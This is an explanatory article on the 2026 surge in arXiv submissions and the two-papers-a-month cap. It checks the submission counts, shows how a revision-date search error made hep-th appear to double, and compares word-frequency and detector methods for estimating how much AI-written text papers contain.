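# The 2026 surge in arXiv submissions: measuring it, screening it and limiting it

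## What arXiv is and what happened in autumn 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of research papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Researchers post papers there before a journal has reviewed them, and sometimes without ever sending them to a journal. They call such a paper a preprint. arXiv is the largest preprint server in the world, with more than three million papers. In September 2026 it received 40,363 new ones, about twice as many as in September two years earlier. On 1 October it limited everyone who submits to two new papers a month, as a temporary measure, while its staff work out how to deal with authors who use increasingly capable AI tools.

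### How a preprint server differs from a journal

A journal editor asks two or three specialists to judge a manuscript. They can request changes or advise the editor to reject it, and the authors may wait months for a decision, or sometimes years in mathematics. If the paper is accepted, readers pay to see it or, at many open-access journals, the authors pay so that readers don't have to.

arXiv leaves most of this out. Posting is free and so is reading. The submitter, meaning the person whose account sends the paper (a physics paper may have hundreds of other authors), picks a category for it. UKSG (2026), a British association of librarians and publishers, puts the number of categories at over 150, in eight subject areas: hep-th takes theoretical high-energy physics, for instance, and cs.AI takes artificial intelligence. A moderator, who is an unpaid volunteer with the highest degree in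 the field, then checks that the paper belongs in its category and meets a minimum standard of scholarly care and interest. Moderators do not referee the paper. arXiv leaves responsibility for the contents entirely with the submitter and disclaims any approval of the methods or conclusions.

A paper that passes goes out in arXiv's next announcement, often the morning after the author sent it. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, moderation can delay a paper, and its identifier comes from the month of its announcement. A paper sent on the last day of September may therefore carry an October number, so monthly counts based on identifiers can differ from counts based on submission dates. Authors can later post corrected versions, which arXiv does not count as new submissions, but they can't easily take a paper back. arXiv considers removal requests only where the submitter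 had no legal right to post the paper, and treats everything else as part of the permanent record.

Researchers rely on arXiv papers that no referee has read in large part because of speed. Convenience also matters. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, an early adopter, writes in *Research paper overload* (2026) that he values arXiv as a place to find papers without a paywall. Once enough researchers post there, their colleagues have to look there too. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the interviewer assumed that physicists read an article on arXiv first and often only there, and arXiv's scientific director, the Penn State astronomer Steinn Sigurðsson, did not object.

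Sigurðsson defends the habit on the grounds that most papers change little in peer review, as several studies have found. He acknowledges that even a tiny change, such as inserting the word "no", can matter. He says reputation discouraged people from posting bad papers on the early arXiv, because its users were professionals who read one another's work and could expect colleagues to notice a bad paper. That deters only people who have a reputation in the field and want to keep it.

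### From envelopes to an independent nonprofit

Physicists shared preprints long before they had a server for them. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, library staff were cataloguing them in 1968. By the 1980s, Sigurðsson recalls, the big institutes mailed out each week's papers, but only to their friends because mailing cost money. Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley and nothing to many other universities. As a graduate student, he waited in a hallway for a professor to finish with the preprints and throw them out.

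Then string theory became fashionable and people were no longer willing to wait. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was emailing the source files of new papers to a list of colleagues, and the list had become cumbersome. In the summer of 1991, at the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado, somebody suggested automating it. Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had written the scripts by the next day. The service ran on a computer under Ginsparg's desk and at first took in about ten papers a month.

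Mathematicians and computer scientists joined gradually. ArXiv moved with Ginsparg to Cornell University in 2001, as Nicola Jones (2026) recounts in *ArXiv Grows Up*, an interview with Greg Morrisett, the Cornell dean who oversaw arXiv. Cornell hosted it for a quarter of a century.

On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit corporation. Its managers gave growth as the main reason. They argued that a service with nearly 30 staff and millions of papers no longer made sense as a university project, and that foreign funders might give more readily to a standalone body than to an American university. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds mathematics and basic science, set up the corporation and appointed its first board. Gary Price (2026), who runs a news site for librarians, reprinted the 30 July announcement naming the eight board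 members and the first chief executive, Penelope Lewis. Lewis took over on 17 August, about six weeks before the cap.

Simons Foundation International has long funded arXiv. Libraries, universities and research laboratories pay for membership, and individuals donate. Some of the larger gifts are for specific work. Price (2025), in *Repositories*, reported $7 million from NASA and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, mainly to finish moving arXiv's ageing software to the cloud and to help readers discover new papers. In September 2026 arXiv announced further multiyear commitments from three philanthropic organisations. Authors pay nothing, so when submissions double, arXiv receives no extra fees to cover the extra work.

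The collection passed three million papers in the spring of 2026. arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), showed 2,983,243 articles available on 12 March. At that year's pace, the remaining 17,000 or so would have taken about three weeks, which puts the milestone around the start of April. Ginsparg had predicted in 2022 that reaching three million would take four and a half years, but it took four.

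### What arXiv lets authors do with AI

arXiv does not forbid authors to use AI. It settled its general policy on 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models (LLMs, AI systems that write text) familiar to the public. Library Learning Space (2023) reprinted the policy at the time, and its main provisions still stand in 2026.

Authors must report any significant use of a text-generating AI, as they would an instrument or a piece of software, following the conventions of their field. Each author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, including any plagiarised passage or wrong reference that an LLM inserts. They may not list the AI as an author, because a program can't take responsibility for a paper or agree to arXiv's terms.

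The policy requires authors to disclose how they used AI and to take responsibility for the result. It sets no maximum share of machine-written text. In its October 2026 announcement, arXiv again allowed such text, on the further condition that the research be of scholarly interest and advance its field.

The phrase "AI paper", common in arguments about the surge, covers at least two things. A paper is AI-assisted if, for example, an astronomer has an LLM smooth her English and write some plotting code, but checks the output and could defend every line. A paper is AI-generated if its text and argument come mainly from an LLM, as when someone types in a request, gets back a twelve-page paper with a bibliography, and uploads it. Real papers fall everywhere between the two, and readers may not be able to tell where from the finished text, because an LLM can leave the same stock phrases in a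 paragraph it only polished as in one it invented.

Critics use "slop" for AI-generated material that people produce in quantity and with little care. But AI use doesn't settle whether a paper is any good, since AI-generated papers can be correct and people can write worthless ones without help. Sigurðsson expects many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about. These are awkward for moderators, who have no error to point to.

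### September to November 2026

The cap was the latest of several restrictions. Over the previous year arXiv had stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. From January 2026 a university email address was no longer enough for first-time submitters, who now needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). By July, authors who left unchecked LLM output in a paper risked a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

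Submissions kept climbing. On 1 October Kat Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, gave the count for the month that had just ended: 40,363, a record. The figure for September 2024 was 20,569, and for September 2016 it was 9,869. The earlier doubling had thus taken eight years and the later one two. (September 2024 is no pre-AI baseline, however. By then ChatGPT had been out for nearly two years.)

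Boboris also reported that the September submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. That is about 22 tickets for every hundred papers, though a single troublesome paper may well account for several. The ticket count reflects workload in a way the submission count can't, because somebody has to deal with each ticket, while a moderator may need only a glance at the title and abstract of a paper that raises no problems.

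The same post announced the cap, which took effect that day in every category. Each submitter can make at most two new submissions per calendar month and have no more than three active at once. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap". The argument is that before AI there was a practical limit to how many independent papers a person could produce, and moderators stepped in when a submitter went well above it, but with AI tools nobody is sure what that limit is now. The cap is meant to give arXiv time to decide what good practice looks like and to improve the moderation tools.

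Matthew Gault (2026), covering the announcement for the technology site 404 Media on 5 October, quoted arXiv's complaints about submissions. Staff were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more salami slicing (splitting one study into several papers), and a marked increase in dense papers written by AI. Only the last complaint is about AI text as such. Researchers were salami slicing long before LLMs, though the tools have presumably made it easier.

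Gault also quoted a statement by Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council. Dietterich blamed a relatively small proportion of authors, who submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. The statement doesn't include a figure for that proportion, which matters because a limit on each submitter makes most sense if the problem comes from a few people who submit a lot.

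Submissions to arXiv set another record in October. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported on 11 November that arXiv had received 42,152 papers that month, the first under the cap. That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by about 1%. The monthly total does not show whether submissions would have risen faster without the cap.

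### The popular version

Most people who heard about these events heard a simpler story. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) wrote on 2 October that submissions were growing in an "uncontrolled and alarming way", that AI was driving most of the growth, and that it let authors flood arXiv with boilerplate. According to the headline on Gault's article, arXiv could not keep up with "AI slop". Frances Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, described the cap as part of a debate about AI "turbocharging low-quality output".

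Neither telescoper nor Gault makes the strongest version of the claim, which is that arXiv never took more than 15,000 papers in a month before AI, that AI then caused a surge of mostly poor papers, and that the repository is now collapsing. Neither piece mentions the 15,000 figure or a collapse.

The September count doesn't establish any of these claims. The claim about 15,000 papers a month is the easiest to test, since anyone can compare it with arXiv's published monthly counts. The claim about AI's share is much harder to test, because a rise that coincides with the spread of LLMs may also include the growth arXiv has had since 1991, and because an author who used an LLM might have written the paper anyway. Judging whether most of the new papers are poor requires reading them or finding a proxy for quality, and the presence of AI text is a bad proxy for the reasons above. "Collapse" is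 the vaguest claim. Dietterich describes delays of days or weeks for some authors, which is serious on a service where people expect to see their paper the next morning, but arXiv kept accepting and announcing papers throughout.

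## Counting the submissions

arXiv publishes a count of new submissions for every month since August 1991. Its statistics page, *Monthly Submissions*, shows the series as a chart and offers the numbers as a download.

Boboris gave the three September figures below when announcing the cap, and the October 2026 figure is from Times Higher Education. Figures for the years between come from other sources. *Preprints*, by the librarian Price (2018), relays arXiv's news of a record in May 2018. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) gives the count for the month ChatGPT came out, and arXiv's *Annual Report 2023* gives the record for 2023.

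| Month | New submissions | Note |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| May 2018 | over 12,000 | a record at the time |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th |
| October 2023 | 20,710 | a record at the time |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | a record at the time |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | a record, and the first month under the cap |

arXiv received 181,630 submissions in 2021, an average of 15,136 a month, so the claim that it never took more than 15,000 papers a month before AI is wrong. The count for November 2022 was also well above 15,000, and ChatGPT can't have contributed much, since it was available for only one day of that month.

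A weaker version of the claim is true. arXiv first received 20,000 papers in a month in May 2023, so no month before ChatGPT's release had half as many submissions as September 2026. Cutts points out that monthly submissions have risen by more since ChatGPT's release than they did between 1991 and its release. The figures in the table support this, since the monthly count rose from zero to 17,271 in 31 years and then by another 23,092 in less than four.

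Figures that understate submissions in the early years need the same check. Open Data Pages, a project that republishes public statistics, puts the 2015 total at about 105,000, or 8,750 a month. A figure of 5,000 a month for that year is therefore too low, and it would also mean that submissions almost doubled by September 2016. Using it as the baseline makes arXiv appear to have grown eightfold since 2015, when it has grown between four and five times.

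### What arXiv counts as a submission

People probably sent arXiv more than the 40,363 papers counted for September, because the series seems to leave out papers that moderators rejected.

The series on arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* statistics page apparently counts only papers that got through moderation, although the page labels them as submissions "received". On 12 March 2026 it showed a total of 2,980,812 submissions. That total excludes 156 articles that arXiv had deleted and 2,431 that it had brought in from elsewhere, which nobody had submitted directly. Adding back the 2,431 gives 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles available to readers. If the total also included the papers that moderators had rejected over 35 years, this sum would be higher than the number available.

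This inference applies to the running total, and a new monthly figure may be less settled. Boboris published the September count on 1 October, before moderators could have finished screening the previous evening's submissions. The count may therefore include some papers they later rejected, or omit some they later accepted.

arXiv uses the word more broadly when it applies the cap. A paper that moderators reject still uses up one of the submitter's two for the month, as 闻乐 (2026) explained in a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

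The published counts leave out rejected papers, so they understate the surge in submissions if moderators have become stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that moderators reject 10% of submissions. The 2026 count of 40,363 would then imply about 44,850 submissions, of which moderators rejected about 4,500. If the rejection rate was also 10% in 2024, submissions would have grown at the same rate as the published counts, because both years' figures would rise by the same proportion. But if the rejection rate rose from 5% in 2024 to 10% in 2026, submissions would have grown from about 21,650 to 44,850, an increase of 107%, compared with 96% in the published counts.

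Besides revised versions, the series leaves out cross-listings, which show a paper in a second category as well as its main one. Revisions and cross-listings make up a large part of arXiv's daily traffic. According to the *Annual Report 2023*, each announcement day that year brought between 690 and 1,035 new papers, plus another 450 to 1,000 items of other kinds, such as replacements and cross-listings. Anyone who counted all of it as new papers could come close to doubling the real number. (By September 2026 new papers alone averaged more than 1,800 per weekday.)

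### How hep-th appeared to double

A mistake of this sort briefly persuaded some physicists that AI had doubled the output of their field. Peter Woit, who writes a blog about theoretical physics at Columbia University, had been speculating about what would happen once AI agents could write papers as good as the typical hep-th paper. In February 2026, for *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), he used arXiv's advanced search to count hep-th papers over the same few weeks of successive years. The counts looked stable for the earlier years but were far higher for the latest winter, so he concluded that submissions had nearly doubled.

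Jerry Ling, a reader, noticed that the search dates each paper by its most recent version by default, so a 2020 paper revised in December 2025 appears as a December 2025 paper. Woit repeated the counts by original submission date and added them to the top of the post. The percentages in this table are calculated from the two sets of counts.

| hep-th papers | By date of latest version | By original date |
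|---|---|---|
| December 2024 → December 2025 | 780 → 1,192 (+53%) | 815 → 855 (+5%) |
| January 2025 → January 2026 | 659 → 1,137 (+73%) | 544 → 617 (+13%) |
| 1–15 February 2025 → 1–15 February 2026 | 333 → 581 (+74%) | 276 → 311 (+13%) |

"The hep-th arxiv apocalypse is not here yet," Woit wrote.

Woit had remarked in the original post that an AI agent could do the analysis better, so Philip Chang tried it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Chang reports in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* that it reproduced Woit's first set of numbers in a few minutes, apart from one month that differed by two papers. When he had it repeat the searches by original date, the doubling largely disappeared. With two more prompts, he extended the study back to 2018 and to three other categories, including cs.AI. He says the whole analysis took about ten minutes.

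If the extra papers were revisions, it was still unclear why revisions had surged. The AI-written analysis that accompanied Chang's numbers treated the surge as real and speculated that authors were using generative AI to revise their papers. Fowlie (2026) was sceptical and tested whether the pattern needed such an explanation.

Fowlie's simulation covers sixty months with no underlying trend. About 250 new papers arrive each month, with some random variation, and each gets one revision when a journal publishes it, on average six months later. The program then dates every paper by its latest version, as arXiv's search does, and this produces a surge at the end of the period very like the one in the real data.

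Consider a field that gets a steady 250 new papers a month, nearly all of which are later revised and so move to the month of their revision. For a month several years ago, the search finds about 250 papers, because nearly all of that month's new papers have moved out and about 250 older ones have moved in. For the final month it finds about 500, because the older papers have moved in as usual but nobody has revised the new ones yet. The months just before it are also inflated, by less the further back one goes, until the effect fades out after about a year. The field therefore seems to have doubled, no matter when one runs the search.

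Fowlie doesn't rule out a real change in revisions. One reader of Woit's blog mentioned that arXiv had recently begun to list hep-th revisions with their full abstracts, which gives authors a reason to post more. But the simulation shows that the surge on its own isn't evidence of AI-written revisions. Another reader, Kevin Zhou, had reported a similar jump in hep-ph (the branch of particle theory closer to experiment), from 667 papers in January 2025 to 1,007 in January 2026. Zhou posted those numbers before Ling pointed out the error, so they probably contain the same error.

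The remaining rise in hep-th in early 2026 is about 13%. Woit put it at two to three standard deviations, and a rough check agrees. The January and February counts add up to 820 in 2025 and 928 in 2026. If papers arrive at random, the typical chance difference between two such counts is about 42, the square root of their sum. The actual difference is 108, or about 2.6 standard deviations. The increase is probably real, but it is much smaller than the doubling people first saw. Woit expected the answer to be clear from the numbers by the end of the year.

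### Which fields grew

Even 13% growth is unusual for high-energy physics, the field in which arXiv began. Physicists in the field produced about 8,800 papers a year between 2000 and 2010 and 10,221 in 2021, an increase of only about 16% in well over a decade. Nearly all of them were already posting their papers to arXiv by the late 1990s, so later growth had to come mostly from more research.

Computer scientists began to adopt arXiv in large numbers around 2007, overtook high-energy physicists in submissions in 2012, and from 2015 submitted at an even faster rate, mainly in machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. Physics as a whole fell below half of all submissions for the first time in 2017. By 2021, physics accounted for 37.4%, computer science for 33.6% and mathematics for 19.6%. This growth in computer science predates ChatGPT, and some of it reflects researchers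 posting papers that they would previously have sent only to a conference or journal.

The most quoted figure for the two years of the surge is a sixfold rise in submissions, but writers disagree about which category it covers. Gault (2026) wrote that submissions had sextupled "in the computer science category". 闻乐, describing the chart in arXiv's October post, reported a rise of more than sixfold in cs.AI. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, read the post the same way.

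The sixfold increase must be in cs.AI, because computer science as a whole can't have grown that much. Computer science made up a third of all submissions in 2021, and its share was rising. A third of the September 2024 total is about 6,900 papers, and six times that is more than 41,000, which is more than arXiv received in all fields in September 2026.

Even the cs.AI figure needs careful interpretation, because authors choose their own category. A paper on training a language model could reasonably go under artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning (cs.LG) or computational linguistics (cs.CL). If more authors now pick cs.AI for work they would once have filed under one of the others, cs.AI would grow even if the total number of papers didn't. The figure also doesn't measure how many papers were written by AI, since the category only describes a paper's subject.

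### Growth rates and the trend before ChatGPT

arXiv's three September figures give two growth rates. For the first eight years the annual rate r has to satisfy 9,869 × (1 + r)⁸ = 20,569, which makes it 9.6%. At that pace submissions double every seven and a half years. The same sum for 2024 to 2026 gives 40% a year, and a doubling in just over two.

Comparing September with September matters because submissions vary by season. When arXiv announced the May 2018 record, its staff said that they typically saw a spike in spring and another in autumn, though not always in the same month, as Price reported. The annual total rose 17%, from 208,493 in 2023 to about 244,000 in 2024, according to the *Annual Report 2023* and Open Data Pages. Comparing October 2023 (20,710 submissions) with September 2024 (20,569) in the table at the start of this section would hide that growth.

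The annual totals also show that neither rate was steady. Submissions grew by only about 2% in 2021, probably because researchers stuck at home during the pandemic in 2020 wrote up what they had, and then had less new data to write about. Submissions grew by 17% in 2024, already well above the long-run rate.

Growth was also uneven in the two years after September 2024. arXiv's running total rose from 1,999,183 at the end of 2021 to 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. Subtracting the totals for 2023 and 2024 from that increase, along with an estimate for 2022 that lies between the 2021 and 2023 totals, leaves 320,000 to 350,000 submissions for the fourteen months or so from January 2025. That is 22,000 to 24,000 a month, or 10 to 19% above the 2024 average. Most of the doubling therefore seems to have come in the second year, and the 40% rate is an average of one year of fairly ordinary growth and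 one of much faster growth.

From September 2016 to November 2022, monthly submissions to arXiv grew by about 9.5% a year. Another 46 months of growth at that rate would have brought them to roughly 24,500 in September 2026. The actual count was 40,363, which is about 16,000 more than the old trend predicts. That excess is about two in five of the month's submissions.

The excess of 16,000 can't be read as a count of the AI papers, one reason being that it depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Submissions between 2016 and 2022 also fit a straight line tolerably well, with each month about 100 papers above the one before. Extending that line gives about 21,900 expected submissions for September 2026 and an excess of 18,500, which is about 2,500 higher. The six years of data don't firmly establish which trend is right.

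A bigger difficulty is that the excess includes the effects of everything that changed after 2022. AI became a much larger research field, and people who join it write papers about AI whether or not they use it to write them. In a comment on Woit's post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder mentioned the growing number of scientists, especially in China, and arXiv's repeated changes to its endorsement and moderation rules. The old trend already includes part of the growth in the number of scientists, so that growth adds to the excess only if it has sped up. The rule changes reduce the excess, since they keep out papers that arXiv would once have accepted. Hossenfelder also expected quick rejections to rise along with submissions, which would mean that the public numbers show only a small part of the problem.

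The 24,500 papers expected from the trend also include AI-written ones, from authors who would have posted something anyway. AI could therefore have written well over 16,000 papers, though the number that exist only because of AI could be well below that.

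## Estimating how much of the rise is due to AI

Asking how much of arXiv's growth is due to AI can mean asking how many papers contain AI-written text, how many were mainly generated by AI, or how many would not exist without AI. AI text in a paper that its author would have posted anyway adds nothing to arXiv's total. But AI can also add a paper that no text detector will find, for example when a physicist uses an LLM to write her analysis code, finishes a paper she would otherwise have dropped, and writes every sentence of it herself.

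*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) argues that "AI is producing more papers" can mean at least four different things, each needing its own data. Word choice is decent evidence of AI-written text. Counting AI-generated papers also requires distinguishing text that AI generated from text that it polished. Counting the papers that exist only because of AI requires estimating what people would have posted without it, and the papers themselves don't contain that information.

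### Word frequencies

LLMs use some words more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pivotal" appears in 1% of the sentences people write and in 5% of those an LLM writes. If it now appears in 2% of sentences in arXiv abstracts, one can treat the abstracts as a mixture, with a as the AI share:

observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

Here 2 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 5, so a is 0.25.

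Researchers estimate the share of AI text in a collection by using a large vocabulary at once. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. For each sentence, researchers calculate its probability in human text and in AI text, then combine the two with weights 1 − a and a, where a is the share of AI text. They then choose the value of a that makes the whole collection most probable. In earlier tests the error was below 3.5%, and having an LLM proofread human text raised the estimate only slightly.

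The method works better for a large collection than for one abstract, which has only a few sentences. Because *a* is a share of sentences, a value of 25% could mean that a quarter of the authors generated their whole abstract, or that all of them used an LLM for a quarter of it.

Liang, Potts and colleagues (2025) made the best-known estimate of this kind, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They sampled up to 2,000 arXiv papers a month from each main category and estimated that AI text made up nearly a quarter of the text in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The share was much lower in mathematics. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which restates the study, gives the full sample as 1,121,912 papers, including some from the biology server bioRxiv and the Nature journals. But the data end in September 2024, before arXiv's submissions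 doubled.

The fitted a also depends on the sample of AI text, which can become outdated as LLMs change. Several of the best-known marker words became rarer in arXiv abstracts starting in April 2024, presumably because authors had learned to delete them or newer models used them less.

A second approach needs no sample of AI-written text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) takes the share of documents that contain a given word, fits a straight line to the years 2018–2022 and extends it. The line predicts that 33% of biomedical abstracts should contain "these" in December 2025, and 50% did. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts edited by an LLM. A better bound allows for the edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Even if every edited abstract contained the word, editing a share b of all abstracts could raise the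 frequency only to 33% + b × 67%, so b must be at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group of markers can raise the bound. But if the group is too large, nearly every human abstract contains one of them, so the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes unstable. The bound also assumes that word frequencies would have continued along a straight line without AI. *Beyond Via* (2026), which applies a similar extrapolation to arXiv, acknowledges that new research topics and writing conventions also change word frequencies.

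*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) shows that the approach fails badly on full papers. On the full text of astronomy papers, the extrapolation method put the assisted share for 2025 at 47%, but the same arithmetic on neutral words, which have no connection with LLMs, gave 51%. The papers had become longer, from a median of about 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. A word that occurs once in 5,000 tokens on average appears in 59% of papers with 4,500 tokens and 72% of papers with 6,400. Using the 2015 share as a baseline would therefore lead to the conclusion that an LLM had helped with at least 32% of papers, even if nobody had used one.

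The astronomers' own model avoids this by using papers whose authors declared LLM use as examples of assisted text, and they conclude that more than half of recent papers are LLM-assisted. Without those examples, their model had the same problem, assigning 57% of papers to an "assisted" group based on words like "galaxy" and "redshift".

### Detectors and their errors

A detector scores one paper or passage at a time. According to the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, the commercial detector Pangram divides a paper into windows of text, gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged. Of the 969 position papers submitted to the 2026 conference, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The organisers say this score means that the authors used AI substantively in many parts of the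 paper, not that AI generated all of the text.

Anyone who turns flags into a share of papers has to allow for two errors. A detector flags some human papers (the false positive rate) and catches only some of the AI ones (its sensitivity). The flagged share is sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share), which rearranges to:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

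Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (2026) uses it for arXiv papers.

In July 2026 dopamine_daddy (2026), the pseudonymous developer of an AI-text detector, posted a widely shared result on the forum Hacker News. The detector had scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers from 2021 to 2026 and flagged about 39% of those from January 2026. The flagged share peaked at 65% in computer science and stayed near 0.7% in mathematics. Among papers from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 0.4%, which is an estimate of its false positive rate.

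The post doesn't report the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI-written papers it flags. If it is 90%, the true share for January is (0.39 − 0.004) / (0.90 − 0.004), or 43%. If it is 60%, the true share is 65%. Sensitivity can't be as low as 60% for computer science, because the 65% peak would then imply that 108% of the papers were AI-written. Sampling error matters less. If the sampled papers were spread evenly over the months, about 190 were from January, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven points either way.

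One reader objected that papers from before ChatGPT make a poor control, since language and research fashions change, and people pick up the style of what they read. If researchers now write more like LLMs, the false positive rate in 2026 may be well above 0.4%.

The detector does seem to miss AI text in proof-heavy mathematics, as its developer suspected. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) took passages from arXiv papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 LLMs write replacements, using the rest of each paper as context. On text extracted from PDFs, the latest version of Pangram caught 69% of the leading models' ordinary prose but only 32% of their proofs.

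They then trained their own detectors. One reads LaTeX, the typesetting code most mathematicians write in. They ran it on arXiv papers that contain a proof, testing one proof and one passage of prose from each. They set the threshold to flag one human-written passage in 10,000.

| Share of passages flagged | Mathematics: prose / proofs | Computer science: prose / proofs | Other fields: prose / proofs |
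|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.0% / 1.0% | 2.8% / 0.3% |
| August 2025 | 8.2% / 2.3% | 24.0% / 15.8% | 19.8% / 10.3% |
| May 2026 | 20.3% / 15.1% | 47.6% / 41.7% | 41.8% / 34.0% |
| August 2026 | 23.1% / 17.6% | 40.8% / 39.8% | 40.7% / 37.5% |

In January 2026 the detector flagged 12.5% of the mathematical prose. If that is near the true share, a detector that flags only 0.7% of mathematics papers is catching about 3% of the AI-written ones. (This is a rough comparison, since one figure is for passages and the other for whole papers.)

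The figures for computer science fell over the summer of 2026, and the fall in the figure for prose from May to August is too large to be due to chance. *MELD* (2026), a study of another detector, shows a steeper drop in cs.AI, from 47% flagged in January to 30% in June. It seems more likely that computer scientists had moved to newer models, whose text the detectors had not learned to recognise, than that they were giving up LLMs.

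New models can quickly make a detector less sensitive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out while Huang and colleagues were finishing their paper. At a slightly stricter threshold, their LaTeX detector caught 82% of proofs by the earlier leading models, but only 40% of Astra's and 43% of Opus's. Adding 1,150 passages by the two new models to the training data raised these rates to 79% and 68%, but improved detection of prose much less. If the detector caught 85% of AI-written proofs, the August figure of 17.6% for mathematical proofs would correct to about 21%. If it caught 40%, the corrected figure would be 44%.

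### Polished or generated?

For September 2024, Liang and colleagues put the AI share of computer science abstracts at nearly a quarter, while the LaTeX detector flagged only 5.8% of computer science prose. Some of this gap comes from the different samples, since authors may well use LLMs more for abstracts than for the body of a paper. The two methods also respond to different amounts of AI. At the threshold used for the arXiv figures, a text-based version of the detector caught 96% of prose passages that an LLM had written from an outline, but only 13% of those where it had rewritten a human paragraph. The mixture method picks up lighter editing. The flagged shares in the table are therefore closer to a measure of generated text, but still an imperfect one, because the detectors wrongly flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and an LLM had polished.

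Huang and colleagues trained another set of detectors to separate the two, adding a third class for text that a person wrote and an LLM polished. These detectors classed at most 1.1% of text windows as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as generated. The researchers had expected to find plenty of polishing on arXiv, and they infer from the result that authors now commonly go beyond it.

That is plausible, but the detectors' training examples of "polishing" were passages that an LLM had rewritten once, in response to a single short prompt. The detectors also misclassified many polished test passages as human. After five rounds of rewriting with an LLM, a text may look generated even though the ideas and the first draft were the author's own. The paper itself mixes human and LLM writing. According to its statement on AI use, the authors wrote the first draft of most of the main text, had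 Claude polish it and then revised it again, whereas Claude mainly generated the first draft of the appendix.

*GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for abrupt changes of style within arXiv papers, which might appear where an author had pasted a generated passage into a human text. It concluded that authors were using LLMs to edit their papers rather than write them. However, the test cannot distinguish an edited paper from one that an LLM wrote from start to finish, because both would have an even style. The study also dates from May 2025, before most of the rise in the table above.

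The share of passages flagged as AI-written can't be read as the share of papers that are AI-generated, because flagged text seems to be concentrated in some papers without filling them. In *MELD*, if one part of a 2026 paper is flagged, the chance that another part is flagged too is 1.9 times the average. If 30% of all passages were flagged, for example, that chance would be 57%. It would be 30% if authors used AI at random throughout their papers, and 100% if every paper were either wholly human-written or wholly AI-written. The intermediate result is consistent with authors using AI to different extents.

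Relying on authors' own disclosures avoids guessing from style. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tracks the share of arXiv mathematics submissions whose authors disclose substantive use of AI, and records what they used it for. Disclosures can reveal that an AI found a proof even if a person wrote it up. But they miss any use that authors don't report, and people who submit careless AI-generated papers seem the least likely to report it.

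### Papers that would not exist without AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much more researchers post once they start using LLMs. The team, which includes arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for social science and law.

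The researchers used abstracts from before 2023 as their sample of human writing, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to get a sample of LLM writing. They scored later abstracts with a version of the mixture method, and counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of the author's first paper to score above a threshold onward. They left out the core AI subfields so that they wouldn't mistake the boom in AI research for a gain in productivity. For 168,553 authors, they compared the change in monthly output after adoption with the change among similar authors who had not adopted.

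| Increase in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The second and third rows are rough stand-ins for non-native and native English speakers. The gains are larger for the authors who probably find writing in English harder, as one would expect if LLMs save time on writing.

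The study also found that polished writing was no longer a reliable sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. This held after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting. The month matters because a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to reach a journal. The researchers found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

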